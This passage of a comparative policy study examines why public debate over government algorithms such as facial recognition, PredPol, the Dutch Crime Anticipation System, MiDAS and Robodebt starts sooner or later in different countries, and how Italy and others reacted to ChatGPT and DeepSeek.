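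Both cases arose in the same country, under the same regulator and privacy law, so legal power alone cannot explain the difference. The school trial was small and easy to understand, and everyone involved knew about it, whereas claimants did not know about the fraud scores.

City leaders in New Orleans, Norfolk and Virginia Beach also raised no objection to their police forces' software at first, because they did not know about it. The Dutch parliament's silence on the SyRI bill needs a different explanation, since parliament had two critical official opinions on the bill.

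Debates also start when people have little prospect of blocking a system, as happened with the International Baccalaureate grades and Robodebt. The power to block a system is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a debate to start. It better explains what happened next, since Robodebt ended in the courts and the American bans came from bodies with the authority to pass them.

Regulators can also make a debate unnecessary by settling a matter quickly, before campaigners have organised. After a hockey riot in Vancouver, an insurance company offered to let the police search its facial recognition system for the rioters. In 2012 British Columbia's privacy commissioner decided that this would require a court order. A country may therefore have little public debate because its regulators are effective.

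### When the system can identify its critics

The police can use facial recognition on the people who protest against it, a difference from nuclear power that matters for this test. EPIC reports that the Russian authorities have repeatedly used it to identify protesters. The German Marshall Fund describes Moscow's plan for live recognition on public cameras across the city and at the entrances of most apartment buildings, where it could identify people on their way to a protest against the cameras.

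Democracies have this problem too. Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades* cites reports that facial recognition has been used on demonstrators and legal observers in the United States. Kuhlmann warns that people may stay away from a protest just because they could be identified. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to stop the federal government from using face surveillance, according to EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics*, so American critics can at least still turn to a legislature.

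Residents of a city with facial recognition cameras may stay quiet because they think objecting is useless, because they think it is dangerous, or both. A lack of blocking power explains only why they would think it useless. If they readily object in anonymous surveys, or through lawyers who do not name them, but do not protest in public, fear is the more likely reason.

### Separating power from knowledge

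Laws that give councils control over surveillance often also require the police to disclose what they use. If debate increases after such a law passes, either the councils' new power or the new information could be the cause.

Comparing American cities could help separate the effect of knowing about a system from the effect of being able to block it. The German Marshall Fund notes that some oversight laws require only disclosure, while others also require the council's approval before the police can acquire a technology. A researcher could compare cities of similar size under each kind of law, recording how many of their newly disclosed systems led to a sustained debate within a year. If debate were more common where the council had to approve the purchase, that would be evidence that the power to block a system itself encourages debate, since residents in both groups had been told about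 the systems.

Cities with more suspicious residents probably also choose stricter laws, so the researcher would need to compare how often each city argued about police technology before its law took effect. How officials apply the law matters too. The German Marshall Fund adds that such laws can depend on cooperative officials and active local campaigners. If a city's council approves every request without discussion, its power to block them is only nominal, and residents may soon stop attending meetings.

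## Checking how a system becomes known: predictive policing

People outside the police can debate a predictive policing system only once they know it exists, and some systems are probably easier to discover than others. When a police force buys software, there is a contract and invoices, and the company usually advertises to other forces. A program written by the force's own analysts may leave few traces outside the force. Critics in different cities can also investigate the same company. If these differences matter, we should expect debate to start sooner where police buy the software from a well-known company than where they build it themselves.

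Police in both the United States and the Netherlands used software that ranks small squares on a map by the likelihood of crime, so comparing the two countries provides a rough test. Many American forces bought their software from PredPol, a Californian company, while the Dutch police wrote their own.

### How PredPol drew its boxes

PredPol grew out of work that university researchers began with the Los Angeles police in 2006. Hvistendahl's *Can 'predictive policing' prevent crime before it happens?* (2016) explains that they borrowed the idea from seismology. Earthquakes happen at a fairly steady rate along a fault, but one earthquake can set off aftershocks nearby. The researchers argued that crime is similar, because some places always attract it and a successful burglary often leads to more in the same neighbourhood.

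The software scores each square on the map from past crimes and gives recent ones more weight. In an invented example, a square normally has a 1% chance of a burglary during a police shift. A burglary there yesterday might add 2 percentage points and one last week half a point, for a total of 3.5%. The software marks the highest-scoring squares, each 500 feet (about 150 metres) across, and the company advised officers to "get in the box" when they had time. Officials in some cities said officers often did their paperwork in these squares, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021).

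PredPol argued that its predictions were unbiased because it left out race and relied on crimes that victims had reported. But Americans reported only 40% of violent crimes in 2020, and White and better-off victims were less likely to report them than Black, Latino and poorer ones. Two areas with the same amount of crime could therefore get different predictions.

### How outsiders found the customers

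The Los Angeles police talked openly about PredPol, but most of its other customers did not, and the company kept its customer list confidential. Boing Boing's *Is this the full list of US cities that have bought* (October 2018) published a list of suspected customers. An anonymous researcher had compiled it from the web addresses of the company's login pages, which pointed to 17 police departments.

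Reporters then filed public records requests and confirmed seven of the 17, according to Vice's *Dozens of Cities Have Secretly Experimented With Predictive Policing Software*. The contracts in Atlanta, Palo Alto, Tacoma and several other cities appeared to have ended between 2014 and 2016, before most residents could have heard of the software.

The Los Angeles police told Vice that they had "no responsive documents", although they were PredPol's best-known customer. Such a reply is not proof that a force has no system.

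The largest disclosure happened by accident, when a link on the Los Angeles police website led reporters from The Markup and Gizmodo to predictions for dozens of forces, stored online without protection. They analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies, made between February 2018 and January 2021. The software predicted more crime in areas with more Black, Latino and poor residents. In Elgin, Illinois, it made 2,900 predictions over 29 months for the area around one low-income housing complex, compared with 154 for a mostly White area about four miles away.

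The data could not show whether officers had gone to the squares or whether the software had caused any arrests. Elgin's deputy police chief said other programmes had brought officers to the housing complex. He also called the software "bias by proxy", and his department had stopped using it.

Even after this much national attention, campaigners in at least six of the cities told The Markup that they had not known their police used PredPol. One was Kenneth Brown, a pastor who had chaired a task force on diversity in Haverhill, Massachusetts. Vice had already named Haverhill as a customer, but placed it in Georgia. Knowing the company's name helped reporters find the contracts, but it did little to help people in Haverhill who had never heard of the reports.

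The leak is also useful for research because it revealed deployments whether or not anyone had complained about them. The 38 agencies used the same product, and reporters exposed them all on the same day, so a researcher could check which cities then had a debate and whether those cities had more local newspapers or stronger advocacy groups. But only 13 agencies answered the reporters' questions, and most of those said they no longer used PredPol, so many residents may have had little left to debate.

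### How Los Angeles and Santa Cruz dropped it

Los Angeles signed its contract with PredPol in 2011. In May 2018 a local group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, published a critical report and asked the police department's inspector general to investigate, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. In March 2019 the inspector general could not determine whether the software had reduced crime. That October the coalition organised a letter in which 450 academics rejected the thinking behind the software.

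The police dropped PredPol in April 2020. The chief, Michel Moore, blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget, but the coalition's Hamid Khan told BuzzFeed News that the decision was "clearly the community rising up". Both may be partly right. The city had frozen new contracts, but the police could have defended the cost more easily if they had been able to show that the software worked.

The police had been open about PredPol for years, so the discovery that it existed cannot explain when the debate started. PredPol became seriously controversial once critics had organised and the police could not show any benefit. The discovery that it might cause harm seems to have mattered more.

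Santa Cruz, where PredPol had its headquarters, started a predictive policing pilot in 2011. A new police chief, Andy Mills, stopped it in 2017, and the city council banned predictive policing in June 2020. The Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020) reports that the vote was unanimous and that an ACLU lawyer heard no speaker oppose the ban. Even PredPol supported the ordinance, which allows predictive policing to return if the council finds that it cannot perpetuate bias. The company said its software already met the ordinance's conditions.

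Santa Cruz's ban on predictive policing software is poor evidence of a two-sided debate, because the police had stopped using the software three years earlier and nobody defended it at the vote. A researcher who counted bans would still list the city as a place of intense conflict.

### Pittsburgh's free pilot

Pittsburgh used software from a university instead of a company. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed it to predict serious violence from reports of minor crimes and emergency calls. The pilot began in February 2017, and Johnson and colleagues write that the public learned of it in October 2018, when the researchers published a paper.

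Hvistendahl had already described Pittsburgh's predictive policing plan in Science in September 2016, before the pilot began. Her article named the software, the first neighbourhood and two of the officers who would use it, and the police chief gave her an interview. Anyone in Pittsburgh could have read it, but no campaign seems to have followed for two years. Researchers should therefore record when people who might object first learned of a system, as well as when somebody first wrote about it.

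Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project* says the pilot cost the police nothing, because officers patrolled the predicted areas in time they already had. A search of contracts or police budgets might therefore have missed the pilot. After reading the paper, students at the university used the state's records law to find out more, and learned that the police and researchers had not meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods involved.

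The researchers had evidence in the pilot's favour from a 12-month crossover experiment, in which areas took turns receiving extra patrols so that each could be compared with itself. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) reports on the trial. According to the university, serious violent crime fell by 34% in places with a temporary rise in risk and by 24% in places with a long history of violence. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. The people who built the software also evaluated it, but this was still far better evidence than Los Angeles had.

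It did not save the project. The pilot had ended in December 2019, and in June 2020, during the national protests against police violence, the students formed a coalition whose petition gathered about 3,600 signatures. Mayor Bill Peduto confirmed that he had no plans to restart the pilot and suggested sending social workers to the "hot spots" instead (Route Fifty, 2020). In September the council banned predictive policing.

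### The Dutch police's own system

The Dutch police called their software the Crime Anticipation System, or CAS. Willems's slide presentation *CAS*, from about 2014, described how the Amsterdam police were already using it. In May 2017, HSD Foundation's *National Police Able to Predict Crime with New Big Data System* announced its national introduction. An academic article, *Predictive policing*, dates nationwide use to 2019 and calls the Netherlands the first country to use such software on that scale. The two dates probably differ because the rollout was gradual.

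CAS divided each police district into squares of 125 by 125 metres. It counted recent crimes of a chosen type in and around each square over 12 weeks, and the known suspects for that type of crime who lived nearby. A logistic regression turned these counts into a probability for each square. Staff combined the resulting map with other police information before recommending where to send officers.

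The Dutch police had a national system, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), that was similar in purpose to PredPol. They announced it themselves and used it for about a decade. Critics did notice it. *The Politics and Biases of the "Crime Anticipation System"* examined its use of population data, and Amnesty International criticised Dutch predictive policing in 2020 (Vice, 2020). *Predictive policing* says that both CAS and SyRI, the welfare fraud system, had attracted a lot of public attention. But a court case ended SyRI, while the police ended CAS after an internal review.

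The police phased CAS out from 1 December 2025. On 24 February 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the police had quietly abandoned it, and two days later a member of parliament, El Abassi, sent the justice minister ten questions. The minister, Van Weel, replied on 30 March that the system's practical value had been unclear and that fixing its shortcomings was not worth the effort. He also said the police had received no indication of actual discrimination and had adjusted the algorithm several times, partly because of critics' concerns. His answers appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), a record of the Dutch lower house.

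Press coverage continued in August, when the investigative outlet Follow the Money published *Politie-algoritme 'voorspelde' jarenlang misdaad. Zonder bewijs dat het werkte* ("Police algorithm 'predicted' crime for years. Without proof that it worked"; Debrauwer and Davidson, 2026). The outlet had also requested internal documents about the decision to stop using the system, according to *Heeft elk veiligheidsprobleem wel een AI-oplossing nodig?* (Drimble, 2026). The 2026 discussion meets the test for a sustained debate because it involved both the press and parliament, had critics and a defender on record, and received coverage in at least three months. Like the debate over the Dutch tracking of unemployed people's IP addresses, it came after the system had stopped.

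### Whether a named company makes the difference

| System | Who supplied it | How outsiders learned of it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredPol, Los Angeles | Company | Police spoke about it openly | Organised criticism by 2018; dropped April 2020 |
| PredPol, smaller American cities | Company | Login pages, records requests and a leak | Often no local debate that reporters could find |
| Pittsburgh's pilot | University | Magazine article, 2016; researchers' paper, 2018 | Ended December 2019; campaign and ban, 2020 |
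| CAS, Netherlands | Police | Police announcements from about 2014 | Ended December 2025; sustained debate by 2026 |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Government bodies | Campaigners' records requests | Sustained debate by 2019; court ruling, 2020 |

These cases only modestly support the idea. Having one company behind many contracts helped reporters, who could use what they found in one city to look for contracts in others. But about seven years passed between the Los Angeles contract and the coalition's report, compared with three years and four months between the start of Pittsburgh's pilot and the students' petition. The Pittsburgh case shows that critics can challenge a system without a company to attack, as the SyRI coalition also did. It doesn't show that university software is easier to challenge, because the 2020 protests probably shortened the wait there.

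A company can also make a system harder to examine. Route Fifty notes that suppliers may keep parts of their software secret to protect their intellectual property. PredPol's customers could refuse to discuss a private firm's product, and the company's change of name to Geolitica made it harder to follow. The company adopted the new name in March 2021, eleven months after the Los Angeles police dropped the software. Johnson and colleagues incorrectly give the gap as one month.

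A comparison within the Dutch police suggests that the kind of prediction may matter more than the supplier. In August 2023 Follow the Money revealed that the police were using RTI-G, an algorithm that estimated whether individuals would become violent. The police could arrest and search the people it selected more often, and confiscate their money and expensive belongings. DutchNews' *Police to stop using algorithm to predict violent behaviour* (2023) reported in the same week that the police had announced they would stop using it "immediately".

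CAS marked squares on a map, so no individual could say it had labelled them dangerous. Van Weel insisted that officers always needed a reason besides the map to check a person. RTI-G also came to light through an investigation, whereas the police had announced CAS as an innovation. Journalists may treat a system as a scandal if it is revealed but as routine news if it was announced, even if hardly anybody heard the announcement.

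The German Society for Civil Rights went to court to challenge the law behind HessenDATA, police software from the American company Palantir that Johnson and colleagues classify as predictive policing. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the provisions on automated data analysis in the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg because they violated the right to informational self-determination, which is people's control over how their personal data is used. The court did not rule on the software itself, and Hesse could keep using HessenDATA under restrictions until it amended its law. Palantir's name may have drawn attention to the case, but the same right would also protect people from a program the police had written themselves. To separate the effect of the name from that of German law, a researcher would need to find a country whose police bought from Palantir without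 much argument.

Research on one country's police can also provide arguments in another country, even when the two countries' police don't share a supplier. In his questions about CAS, El Abassi cited *Automated Racism*, a report that Amnesty's British branch had published in January 2025, so the Dutch debate of 2026 had some connection to the British one.

### Records requests, purchases and registers

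Freedom-of-information laws work best when somebody already suspects that a system exists. The reporters investigating PredPol had the login pages to go on, and the Pittsburgh students had the researchers' paper. Officials may still refuse to disclose information. A lawyer for the sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, would not confirm that the office used PredPol, arguing that criminals might outwit the software if they knew.

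A researcher can search procurement notices, in which governments advertise planned purchases or announce contracts, without already suspecting a particular deployment. The search terms can be a company's name or phrases such as "crime prediction". But some PredPol contracts cost as little as $4,500 a year and could easily be too small for a city to advertise. The search would also miss free pilots like Pittsburgh's and most of the work that police analysts do themselves.

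Those gaps matter more as agencies build their own tools. In September 2026, according to Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, the news site 404 Media revealed that the US Border Patrol was running secretive predictive policing units. The units analyse people's financial activity and other data, then pass names of interest to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of a specific crime. A driver told only about a traffic offence has no reason to ask for records about an algorithm.

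An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems that government bodies use. It can include software that the government did not buy. The entry *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists the police as the supplier and describes the system's purpose, data and statistical method. It says that the police had assessed the effects on human rights, but gives no figures on how often the predictions were right.

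The register also omits that CAS used neighbourhood statistics on income, age and household type until 2022, a fact Van Weel disclosed in his answers to parliament. Someone who read only the register would see a system based on police records and miss the data that critics were most likely to object to.

CAS is a small test of whether a register can start a debate. The register listed the system as in use by June 2024, and no sustained argument seems to have followed. On 12 December 2025 the police changed its status to "out of use". The end of a national policing system was then public for 74 days before a major newspaper, NRC, reported it. NRC may have learned of the change from the register, or equally from a source in the police.

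None of the other cases here began with a register either. That is weak evidence against registers, because most of the American police forces had none when they adopted their software. A register may also help indirectly, by giving journalists the name of a system and the title of an assessment they can request.

A better test would be to record, for every police system on the Dutch register, when its entry appeared, when the first critical news report came out and whether the reporter mentioned the entry. If critical reports cited new entries and came out soon after them, that would suggest the register had helped start the argument. If reporters relied on leaks and insiders, the register would be more useful for checking a story than for finding one. The researcher would also need to look for systems the police never entered, since Van Weel said only that assessments "that can be made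 public" appear there.

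## Testing harm, attitudes and culture as explanations

Debate may differ between countries for a simpler reason. People may protest wherever a system seriously harms them, or wherever they distrust the state. Or the difference may be cultural, with some nations valuing privacy more than others. If any of these explanations were right, how the press works, who can sue and how a system becomes known would matter less.

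All of these explanations are plausible. Robodebt sent false debts to hundreds of thousands of people, which very likely contributed to the outcry. Researchers can also test the explanations, since debate should start earlier and be louder where there is more harm, more distrust or more concern for privacy.

### Michigan's false fraud accusations

In October 2013 the American state of Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to handle unemployment claims. The state needed money. Its unemployment agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors thought the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Officials also hoped to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff (Charette, *Michigan's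 MiDAS Unemployment System*).

MiDAS could decide that a claimant had committed fraud and demand repayment without anybody checking. Some of its mistakes resembled Robodebt's. Employers reported wages quarterly, and the agency later found that some people had not earned those wages in the weeks they claimed benefits.

The penalties were far harsher than Australia's. A person accused of fraud had to repay the benefits plus a 400% penalty, so somebody who had received $10,000 would get a bill for $50,000, plus interest. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* describes clients with bills as high as $100,000. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but the agency sent many of the letters to old addresses and treated its decisions as final even if people had never received them. It could then take money from their wages and tax refunds. Some people went bankrupt or lost their homes.

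Many accounts give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an early stage of the state's review, when officials had overturned 20,965 of the 22,427 cases they had examined (Associated Press, 2017). *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) reports the final results. Officials reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, for a total of about 44,000 reversals, or 70%.

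The state added that in most of these cases people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. If so, Michigan's error was mostly in alleging fraud, while Australia was wrong about whether people owed anything. The state had an interest in saying this, and Carr reports that lawyers found the state had no evidence for its accusations. Even if the state was right, $40,000 of that $50,000 bill would have been unjustified.

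### Whether more harm brought more debate

The table compares the two schemes. The population shares are rough, and the Australian figures count people who were due refunds, not everyone who received a letter.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 381,000 due refunds | 49,910 accused of fraud |
| Share of the population | About 1 in 60 Australians | About 1 in 200 people in Michigan, or 1 in 6,400 Americans |
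| Penalty | Up to 10% | 400% |
| Average refund | About A$2,000 | About US$2,100 by January 2017 |
| Time from launch to public criticism | About six months from the full launch | At most 22 months |
| End of the disputed method | November 2019 | August or September 2015 |

If harm per person drove debate, MiDAS should have caused the larger national scandal, because its bills were much bigger and came with an accusation of fraud. The refunds were about the same size, but they don't measure what people suffered while the agency pursued them.

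MiDAS almost certainly provoked a sustained debate within Michigan. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (August 2015) described a "mounting chorus of critics" while state officials were still defending the system. Claimants sued that year, a member of Congress called for a review, and legislators later cut the penalty to 100%.

The United States as a whole seems to have paid much less attention. Magazines were still introducing the affair to their readers years later, in Charette's 2018 article and Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020). Nothing in the American case resembles a royal commission either, though a proper comparison would need a monthly count of stories in national outlets.

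The number of people affected fits the difference in debate better than the harm to each person does. An Australian was roughly a hundred times as likely as an American to be among the victims. Robodebt was also a national scheme with a national minister to blame, whereas each American state runs its own unemployment system. The comparison does not show which of these two explanations matters more, but either is more convincing than harm per person.

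Harm also doesn't explain why the Australian debate rose and fell, since false debts were still accumulating when journalists lost interest. Steketee (2018) reports in *Government by algorithm* that the controversy had died down by April 2018, although the main elements of the scheme remained and the government was expanding them.

The Michigan case drew less national debate, but the state was no slower to act and stopped letting the software decide alone within two years. Kohl quotes the supplier as saying that officials asked the company to turn the system off only once the newspapers had made it a big enough issue, while Charette credits federal pressure and a lawsuit.

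Compensation is a poor measure of harm. A table in *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists Robodebt at $2.4 billion, 120 times the $20 million it lists for MiDAS, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the Australian scheme's total cost to the government, in Australian dollars. The second is one settlement, which Bridge Michigan (2024) reports will go to about 3,200 people after nearly nine years in court. It leaves out $20.8 million in earlier refunds and everyone who did not join the case.

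Debate also produced much of the evidence of harm, as with the Robodebt inquiry. Michigan's error rate became public because a congressman, Sander Levin, asked for the review. Ranking countries by documented harm would therefore partly measure how much debate each had.

### Attitudes to facial recognition in four countries

Surveys can test more directly whether distrustful or privacy-minded nations argue more. In *Between security and convenience*, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) surveyed 6,633 internet users in China, Germany, Britain and the United States in August and September 2019. They asked, "In general, do you accept or oppose the use of facial recognition technology?" The results exclude the 8% who had never heard of the technology.

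| Country | Accept in general | Oppose in general | Accept government use | Accept central government running it | Accept private companies running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67% | 9% | 51% | 60% | 17% |
| Britain | 50% | 22% | 42% | 47% | 20% |
| United States | 48% | 25% | 37% | 35% | 30% |
| Germany | 38% | 31% | 38% | 37% | 15% |

Britons and Americans gave almost the same answers to the general question. General acceptance of the technology therefore can't explain why several American cities banned police use at about that time while British police kept their cameras.

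Distrust of the state is a somewhat better explanation, since Americans were 12 points less willing than Britons to let central government run the system. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* (Ritchie, Cartledge and colleagues, 2021) found a similar gap in trust in the police. It surveyed 1,107 people in Britain, 1,001 in Australia and 1,016 in the United States around the start of 2020. In Britain, 63% trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, compared with 60% in Australia and 53% in the United States.

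But the same Americans were more willing to let the police use it to track citizens. About 32% agreed, compared with 24% of Britons and 20% of Australians. In all three countries, between 42% and 44% trusted the government to use it responsibly. So depending on the question, Americans look more suspicious than Britons, less suspicious or about the same. Someone who already knew about the American bans could easily pick the question whose answer fits them.

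Neither survey used a random sample. Kostka and colleagues recruited people through mobile apps and websites that offered small rewards, and Ritchie and colleagues relied mostly on websites that pay people to answer questions. People recruited this way may be more comfortable with technology than others in their country. If this bias is similar everywhere, it probably matters less for comparing countries than for estimating how many people in one country object.

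### Automated decisions in three welfare states

Facial recognition is fairly easy to picture, but most automated welfare decisions are not, so for *Automation scenarios*, Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024) gave people short descriptions of imaginary systems. They surveyed 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden in autumn 2021, with response rates of 15% to 17%. The countries have different kinds of welfare state, and the researchers expected people's experience of their own welfare state to shape their views.

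One system sorted job seekers into groups for training and support. Another predicted which children were at risk of harm at home, and a third used facial recognition to pick out people for the police to stop and search. The table gives the average rating for each, from 1 (most negative) to 4 (most positive).

| Country | Sorting job seekers | Predicting risk to children | Facial recognition by police |
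|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2.27 | 2.85 | 2.83 |
| Germany | 2.47 | 2.79 | 2.71 |
| Sweden | 2.35 | 2.90 | 2.67 |

Each country was the most positive about one of the systems, and the differences between countries were small. By the researchers' measure of effect size, country of residence accounted for about 3% of the variation in views on sorting job seekers and about 1% for each of the other systems. Swedes were not unusually relaxed about automation, so their attitudes are unlikely to explain why they ignored the fraud scores for so long.

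The Dutch evidence fits this explanation even less well. Kaun and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which most Dutch participants thought automated decisions were fairer than human ones. Yet the Dutch were arguing about SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal around that time.

The results for trust were also unexpected. Among people of similar age, education and enthusiasm for automation, those with more trust in institutions such as parliament, the police and the courts tended to be more sceptical of the imaginary systems. They may have trusted the existing officials and seen no reason to replace them. In London, by contrast, *Live facial recognition* (Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues, 2020) treats trust in the police as a predictor of support for the cameras. A national trust score could therefore predict more debate about one system and less about another.

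### Why attitudes are a poor guide to debate

People can't object to a particular system they don't know about, whatever they think of such systems in general. About a fifth of the Germans in Kostka and colleagues' survey said they had seen facial recognition in streets and railway stations, although it had been tried at only one station, Berlin Südkreuz. They had probably seen ordinary cameras. In Ritchie and colleagues' survey, 31% either did not know that their country used facial recognition or knew nothing about how it was used. More recently, Policing Insight's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* reported that public understanding in Britain still lagged far behind the technology, while proposed reforms would give the police five times as many live facial recognition vans.

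The use described in the question also matters much more than the country. Across the three countries in Ritchie and colleagues' study, 89% of people agreed with the police using facial recognition to search for someone who had committed a crime, but only 25% agreed with tracking citizens. That 64-point gap is more than five times the largest difference between the countries on police tracking. A summary of 15 studies republished by the technology site Stuff describes a similar pattern, with little resistance in airports and frequent controversy in shops. A debate may therefore depend on whether people come to see a system as a way to catch criminals or to follow everyone, and campaigners, police and journalists all try to influence that.

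Some people may also hide their views. Kostka and colleagues warn that Chinese respondents may have feared reprisals, even though the survey was anonymous. Other Chinese surveys on narrower questions found far more concern. In one of about 6,100 people, 75% wanted the option of using traditional identification instead of facial recognition. Ritchie and colleagues cite another, by a Beijing news organisation's think tank, in which over 80% opposed it in the city's commercial zones. These surveys used different samples and questions, but criticising a shopping centre is presumably safer than criticising the state. The 9% opposition in Kostka and colleagues' survey is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese public has accepted the cameras.

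Finally, attitudes may be the result of a debate rather than its cause. Ritchie and colleagues also held discussion groups in Britain, Australia and China in 2019. The British and Australian participants mentioned negative press reports and worried about errors with non-White faces, while the Chinese participants did neither. The researchers think media coverage may explain some of the differences between countries. If so, a survey taken after a scandal partly measures the scandal's effect on attitudes. To test whether attitudes cause debate, a researcher would need answers from before outsiders discovered the system, but most surveys on the subject began only after it became controversial.

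### Culture and changes within a country

Kostka and colleagues' survey shows no sign of greater hostility to facial recognition in the former East Germany, where people lived under a surveillance state until 1989, than in the former West. In the East, 40% of people accepted the technology, compared with 37% in the West. The cultural explanation, which is most persuasive for Germany, predicts more hostility in the East, because people who remember a surveillance state might be expected to resist a new one. The comparison is only a partial test, because many people have moved since reunification and the survey included just 172 easterners, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points.

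Cultural explanations are also easy to fit to a result afterwards. Kaun and colleagues suggest that Swedes liked the child protection system because of Sweden's long regard for children's rights, and that Estonians liked police facial recognition because digital government is part of their national identity. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the same national identity could have explained equally well why Estonians were keenest on sorting job seekers, if that had been the result. The researchers describe their study as exploratory, and a firmer test would be to predict the order of the countries before seeing the answers.

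The greatest difficulty for the cultural explanation is that a country's reactions can change faster than its culture. The Dutch went from silence about SyRI to a sustained debate within six years, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius credit the court case with triggering that debate. In 2024, Swedes took up much the same complaint about the fraud scores that they had ignored in 2018, and New Orleans reversed its ban on facial recognition within two years.

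Concern for privacy may not lead to debate until somebody reveals a system. If so, the time to a debate should run from discovery instead of deployment, and if the cultural explanation is right, privacy-minded countries should react faster once they know. The Dutch did react faster than the Swedes to the IP checks on unemployed people, but the recent Dutch scandal and the secret cookies could explain that equally well.

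### How much these causes can still explain

A country's culture and general level of trust are much the same for every AI system it uses in a given period. They can explain why one country reacts faster than another on average, but not why the same country reacts quickly to one system and slowly to another.

Those differences within a country are large. Dutch debate took about a year to start over the IP tracking, roughly four years over SyRI (counting from its first use by municipalities), and about twelve years over the police's Crime Anticipation System. That range is about as wide as the difference in delay between Robodebt and the Swedish fraud scores. Three systems are too few for a reliable percentage, and critics had noticed the police system earlier. Still, if the Dutch cases are typical, culture and general trust probably account for well under half of the variation in how long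 debates take to start.

Harm is a stronger explanation, because it differs from one system to the next. The number of people affected and whether they can see what has happened to them probably explain much of why Robodebt became a national scandal so quickly. The severity of the harm to each person explains less, judging by MiDAS.

Attitudes may have their largest effect before a system exists. In *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Public Sector*, Engel reports that German authorities have not used facial recognition widely, and that a governing coalition's agreement rejected biometric surveillance. He suggests that this reluctance may be why the German word for facial recognition appears in only 53 of the 1.6 million court decisions in a legal database. As in Chicago and Detroit, objections may have kept the cameras off the streets, so a comparison that starts from a list of deployments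 will understate the effect of attitudes.

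## Comparing national reactions to general-purpose AI

Welfare agencies used different software and started using it at different times, which made fair comparisons hard to find. General-purpose AI, such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task, removes much of that variation. When a company releases a chatbot across most of the world on one day, people in Rome and Jakarta get nearly the same product at the same time, and they can learn about it without a leak. If Italians then argue about it and their neighbours don't, the cause is probably a difference between the countries.

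The match between countries is still imperfect. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia when it launched, so a lack of complaints there means little. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but to the European Union only in July, after the Irish data protection authority asked for more information about privacy. Such delays are themselves a result of national differences. Even a simultaneous launch can fall during an election campaign in one country and the summer holidays in another.

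### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train the model, and did not check users' ages. It also said ChatGPT's answers about people could be wrong. OpenAI closed the service to users in Italy and reopened it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of data in training, and a question about users' ages.

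The rest of the European Union had the same privacy law, the GDPR. Normally, the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters takes the lead. OpenAI had no European headquarters then, so any national authority could have acted as Italy's did. The French authority looked into complaints. Spain's opened an inquiry two weeks after the Italian order, on the day the European authorities set up a joint task force. Ireland's commissioner, Helen Dixon, warned against rushing into bans.

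The product, the law and the legal power were therefore much the same in all these countries, but only Italy used the power. The Garante's habits seem the best explanation. Eight weeks earlier it had taken similar action against Replika, a companion chatbot, partly because of the risk to children. In 2021 it had restricted TikTok after the death of a ten-year-old girl in Palermo.

Public pressure explains less, because the loudest argument in Italy came after the order. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the decision disproportionate, and people who had never thought about data protection could not open a tool they used. The suspension led to much of the debate, so a researcher who treated it as a sign of earlier public concern would have the sequence backwards. In the welfare cases, by contrast, debate sometimes led to a ban.

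### DeepSeek and the meaning of a Chinese supplier

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and the model quickly became known in many countries. A week after the release, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

| Place | Reaction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| India | Minister announced plans to run the model on Indian servers | 30 January 2025 |
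| Italy | Data protection authority ordered a block | 30 January |
| United States | Texas banned it on state devices, and other states followed; no national block | From 31 January |
| Taiwan | Government banned its use by public bodies | By 3 February |
| Australia | Government banned it on official devices | 4 February |
| South Korea | Data protection authority had new downloads suspended | 15 February to 28 April |
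| Germany | Berlin's data protection authority reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful | June |

Italy was again among the first countries to act, restricting DeepSeek 10 days after its release, compared with 120 days for ChatGPT. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had learned from the ChatGPT case which questions to ask. It also had less to negotiate over, because OpenAI had offered changes, while DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

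Of the reactions in the table, those of the Italian and South Korean authorities were meant to protect the public's data, while those of Australia, Taiwan and Texas were meant to protect government data and left everyone else free to use the app. A rule for official devices needs only an order from a minister or governor, and it gives ordinary users little reason to argue. Counting all of these as "bans" would make Australia look as restrictive as Italy.

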